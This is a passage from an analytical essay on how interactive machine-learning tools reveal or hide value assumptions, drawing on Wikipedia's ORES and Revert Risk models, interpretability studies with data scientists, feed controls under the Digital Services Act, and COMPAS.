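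The study found no obvious conflict between the groups, but their values often conflicted. Patrollers want to remove bad edits fast, and the software can help them do it within seconds. One developer worried that well-meaning beginners will feel attacked if they're immediately notified that their edit is gone. He suggested dealing with such cases later, since at worst someone sees a formatting error for an hour, or perhaps a day. The speed of removal thus reflects an assumption about whether the reader's or the beginner's experience matters more, and the model's scores don't show that assumption.

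Another assumption was in the layout of Huggle, a program that patrollers use to review edits quickly. Huggle made it easy to undo an edit but had no button for editing the page. Halfaker pointed out that patrollers would therefore often undo an almost good edit, although fixing it would have improved the article more. Even a perfectly fair model could not have corrected this problem with the layout.

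The interviews also suggest that people can change a setting without understanding it. Editors could move a slider to choose which edits they saw. One had found a position that worked for him but didn't know if it would suit anybody else, and asked for plain buttons that would show only the good edits, only the bad ones or those in the middle. A developer noted that the filters can serve two different purposes, removing vandalism and helping beginners, and that the interface doesn't explain this. People who switch between the two may become impatient with well-meaning beginners.

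Halfaker was an interviewee and an author of this study, though he took no part in analysing the interviews or writing the results. The researchers found newcomers especially hard to recruit, so the group whose treatment caused most concern contributed least. When they posted a draft for the wider community, editors agreed with the five values and insisted that human authority was critical. The findings also reached at least one later team of model builders. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) says insights and recommendations from the interviews inspired its work.

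### What replaced ORES

Wikimedia planned to move the infrastructure behind ORES to a newer service, Lift Wing, by 30 September 2023 without most users noticing. The old models moved too, but *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a ticket on Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, offers new models called Revert Risk in place of the "damaging" and "good faith" models and describes them as more precise.

Revert Risk estimates how likely someone is to undo an edit, which is a different question from the ones patrollers had helped write. An honest mistake and an act of vandalism may both be certain to be undone, so a reviewer can't tell from the score alone which editor deserves a friendly message. Halfaker and Geiger had also long been concerned about treating past reverts as the truth, because those reverts can contain the community's own biases.

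Wikimedia had a good reason for the change. It had trained the older models one wiki at a time and reached only about a tenth of the wikis, whereas a model that doesn't depend on language can serve them all. Serving small communities by dropping a distinction that larger ones had asked for is defensible, but it is also a value assumption, and it is easy to overlook. Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* page includes code that converts a Revert Risk answer into the format of an ORES score, so that software can handle both. If a tool's developer swapped the models without changing the labels on the screen, users would have no way to notice that the score now measured something different.

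Some people did notice the models' assumptions. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a commenter doubted that the new model would suit Wikidata, where the old models worked quite differently from those on other wikis. But another ticket there complains that the foundation's public pages on machine learning are out of date and misleading about ORES and Lift Wing. A volunteer who wanted to find out which model was scoring their edits could easily read about the wrong one.

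### Displays that reassure people

Wikipedia's volunteers mostly found problems by looking at decisions that seemed wrong. Many tools display how a model works to help people find such problems, but these displays can make people trust a faulty model more. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this on data scientists, who should be able to read these displays better than almost anyone.

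The researchers took census records used to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 and added several problems of the kind data scientists had described to them. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and the model. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to a prediction, had a printed tutorial, and answered questions aimed at the problems. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

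| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data, from 1994, may not suit present-day use | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under several names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and concluded that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and free to download. Eight of the eleven participants missed the arbitrary ranges, which are the closest of these problems to a value assumption because a cut-off at 30 or 60 hours resembles a cut-off at thirty minutes.

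Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations, and they rated the model about as ready for use as everyone else did. Across the survey, only about a third of people gave the model a neutral or low rating for readiness. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled by the rearranged charts.

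Respondents who saw the same kind of chart also differed in whether they noticed a value assumption or explained it away. One saw that marital status was the strongest predictor of income and asked whether a lender should approve married people and refuse single ones. Another, who saw the same unaltered charts, thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to have inherited money.

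*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports more encouraging results. Ten practitioners used a different explanation tool, and most answered questions with it successfully, though they struggled with some of the background concepts. The researchers stress that even experienced people need well-designed tutorials. The two studies are compatible because answering a question with a chart is easier than realising that the chart shows something wrong. A person looking for a value assumption usually has to notice the problem without anyone there to ask the right question.

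### Controls on recommendation feeds

Far more people see feeds ranked by software than ever see a vandalism score. In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several ways to rank content must also let users switch between them easily where the ranking appears.

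This guarantees that platforms display something, but people are unlikely to notice it in a long legal document. Article 27 also doesn't itself require platforms to offer more than one way of ranking. The description of a "main parameter" can be accurate but uninformative. For example, "We show you posts that are relevant to you" leaves out whether the software judges relevance by what people say they value or by how long they keep watching.

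Some platforms now put information about the ranking into the feed itself. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", for instance, shows people topics the software has inferred they like and lets them adjust the list. This is much easier to notice than a legal document, and most people can understand a list of topics. But the list describes the user, not the aim of the ranking. Someone could remove "celebrity gossip" and still not learn how the ranking weighs their stated interests against the time they spend on the feed.

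Users also can't easily tell whether such a control does anything. Feeds change constantly, so a person who presses "not interested" and then sees fewer cookery videos can't know if the button was responsible. A fair test would randomly disconnect the button for half the users and compare what everyone sees afterwards. If people with the disconnected button were just as satisfied, satisfaction would not be evidence that the working button had any effect. An outsider could request two scores for the same Wikipedia edit and compare them, but usually only the company can run such an experiment directly on a commercial feed.

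### What evaluations measure

Studies of interactive tools rarely count the assumptions that people discover. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 19 systems from papers published between 2012 and 2017. They chose research on visualisation and human-computer interaction, expecting those studies to evaluate more than the algorithm's performance. The studies used measures including speed, errors, ease of use, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. Some recorded new insights into the data, but not into the system's values. Most evaluated only one aspect of the system, and few closely examined how well the person and the machine worked together.

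There are practical reasons for this. A researcher can time a task or hand out a satisfaction form in an hour. But satisfaction is a poor substitute for discovery, as Solomon and colleagues' equally well-liked previews showed. Accuracy is simple to calculate if the data come with correct labels, although Boukhelifa and colleagues note that such labels don't always exist. To measure discovery, researchers have to know what there was to discover. Kaur and colleagues managed this by planting faults, but researchers will not list a value assumption that they share with the designers. Participants also bring different knowledge. A pantry worker may see in a minute what a student recruited for the study would never see, and averaging their results would hide the difference.

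One study in the review suggests that an interactive system has succeeded when people forget they are giving information to an algorithm and concentrate on their task. That is a sensible aim for software that helps an analyst arrange documents, but in a system that allocates food, a user who has forgotten about the algorithm is unlikely to question its objective. Eleven of the 19 systems inferred at least some feedback from people's behaviour, so their users may not always have known what they were teaching the software.

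Boukhelifa and colleagues also point out that designers have a hidden role, because they decide what the algorithm should optimise and set the defaults. A study that gives everyone the same objective and defaults can't measure the influence of either. Their own tool, EvoGraphDice, helps people search for interesting patterns in data. It combines the scores users give charts with preferences it infers from the charts they ranked highly. The two sources count equally by default, but users can change the balance at any time, so the tool displays an assumption and lets people control it. To find out whether users noticed the assumption, an evaluation would have to record who changed the balance and why.

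### Whether one discovery is enough

People who build these tools can reply that neither the number of users nor an average over them is a good measure of a tool's value, because what a few users find can lead to corrections that affect many people. Very few Wikipedia editors ever rescored an edit as though someone else had written it, but the engineers who did confirmed a bias that affected everyone without an account. English Wikipedia gets about 142,000 edits a day, so a correction that changed the outcome for one in a thousand would affect 142 edits daily.

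The argument that these tools expose hidden value assumptions is strong when the discovery reaches someone who can act on it. In three cases, people outside the engineering team could influence what happened next. The Italian volunteers had engineers who read their page, and the Spanish editors had an administrator who could block a bot. Dutch Wikipedians initially rejected a model that would rate articles, partly because they thought an algorithm couldn't measure the kind of quality they cared about. They agreed to a trial after learning that it could use their own quality scale and that only people who wanted the ratings would see them.

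Halfaker and Geiger contrast this with COMPAS, software that gives American judges a risk score for people charged with a crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica alleged that it was racially biased, which led to a long public argument about what fairness should mean. The assumptions in COMPAS have probably had far more attention than anything in ORES. But its maker, Northpointe, controlled the training data, the models and the screens that showed judges the scores, and a court that wanted the models retrained had to pay the company to do it. Even defendants who knew about the dispute had no way to change their scores.

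A person's account of discovering a hidden assumption isn't enough evidence, because the person can be wrong. Someone who sees three newcomers have good edits reverted may suspect the model is biased against newcomers when it is equally inaccurate for all editors. ORES-Inspect lets people check such suspicions by comparing groups, which is useful even if few people do it.

The few volunteers who audit a model also tend to be people who have stayed, know where to complain and have time to collect examples. A beginner who left for good after their first edit was removed within seconds may have had the clearest evidence of the values built into the system, but would not have been there to report it.
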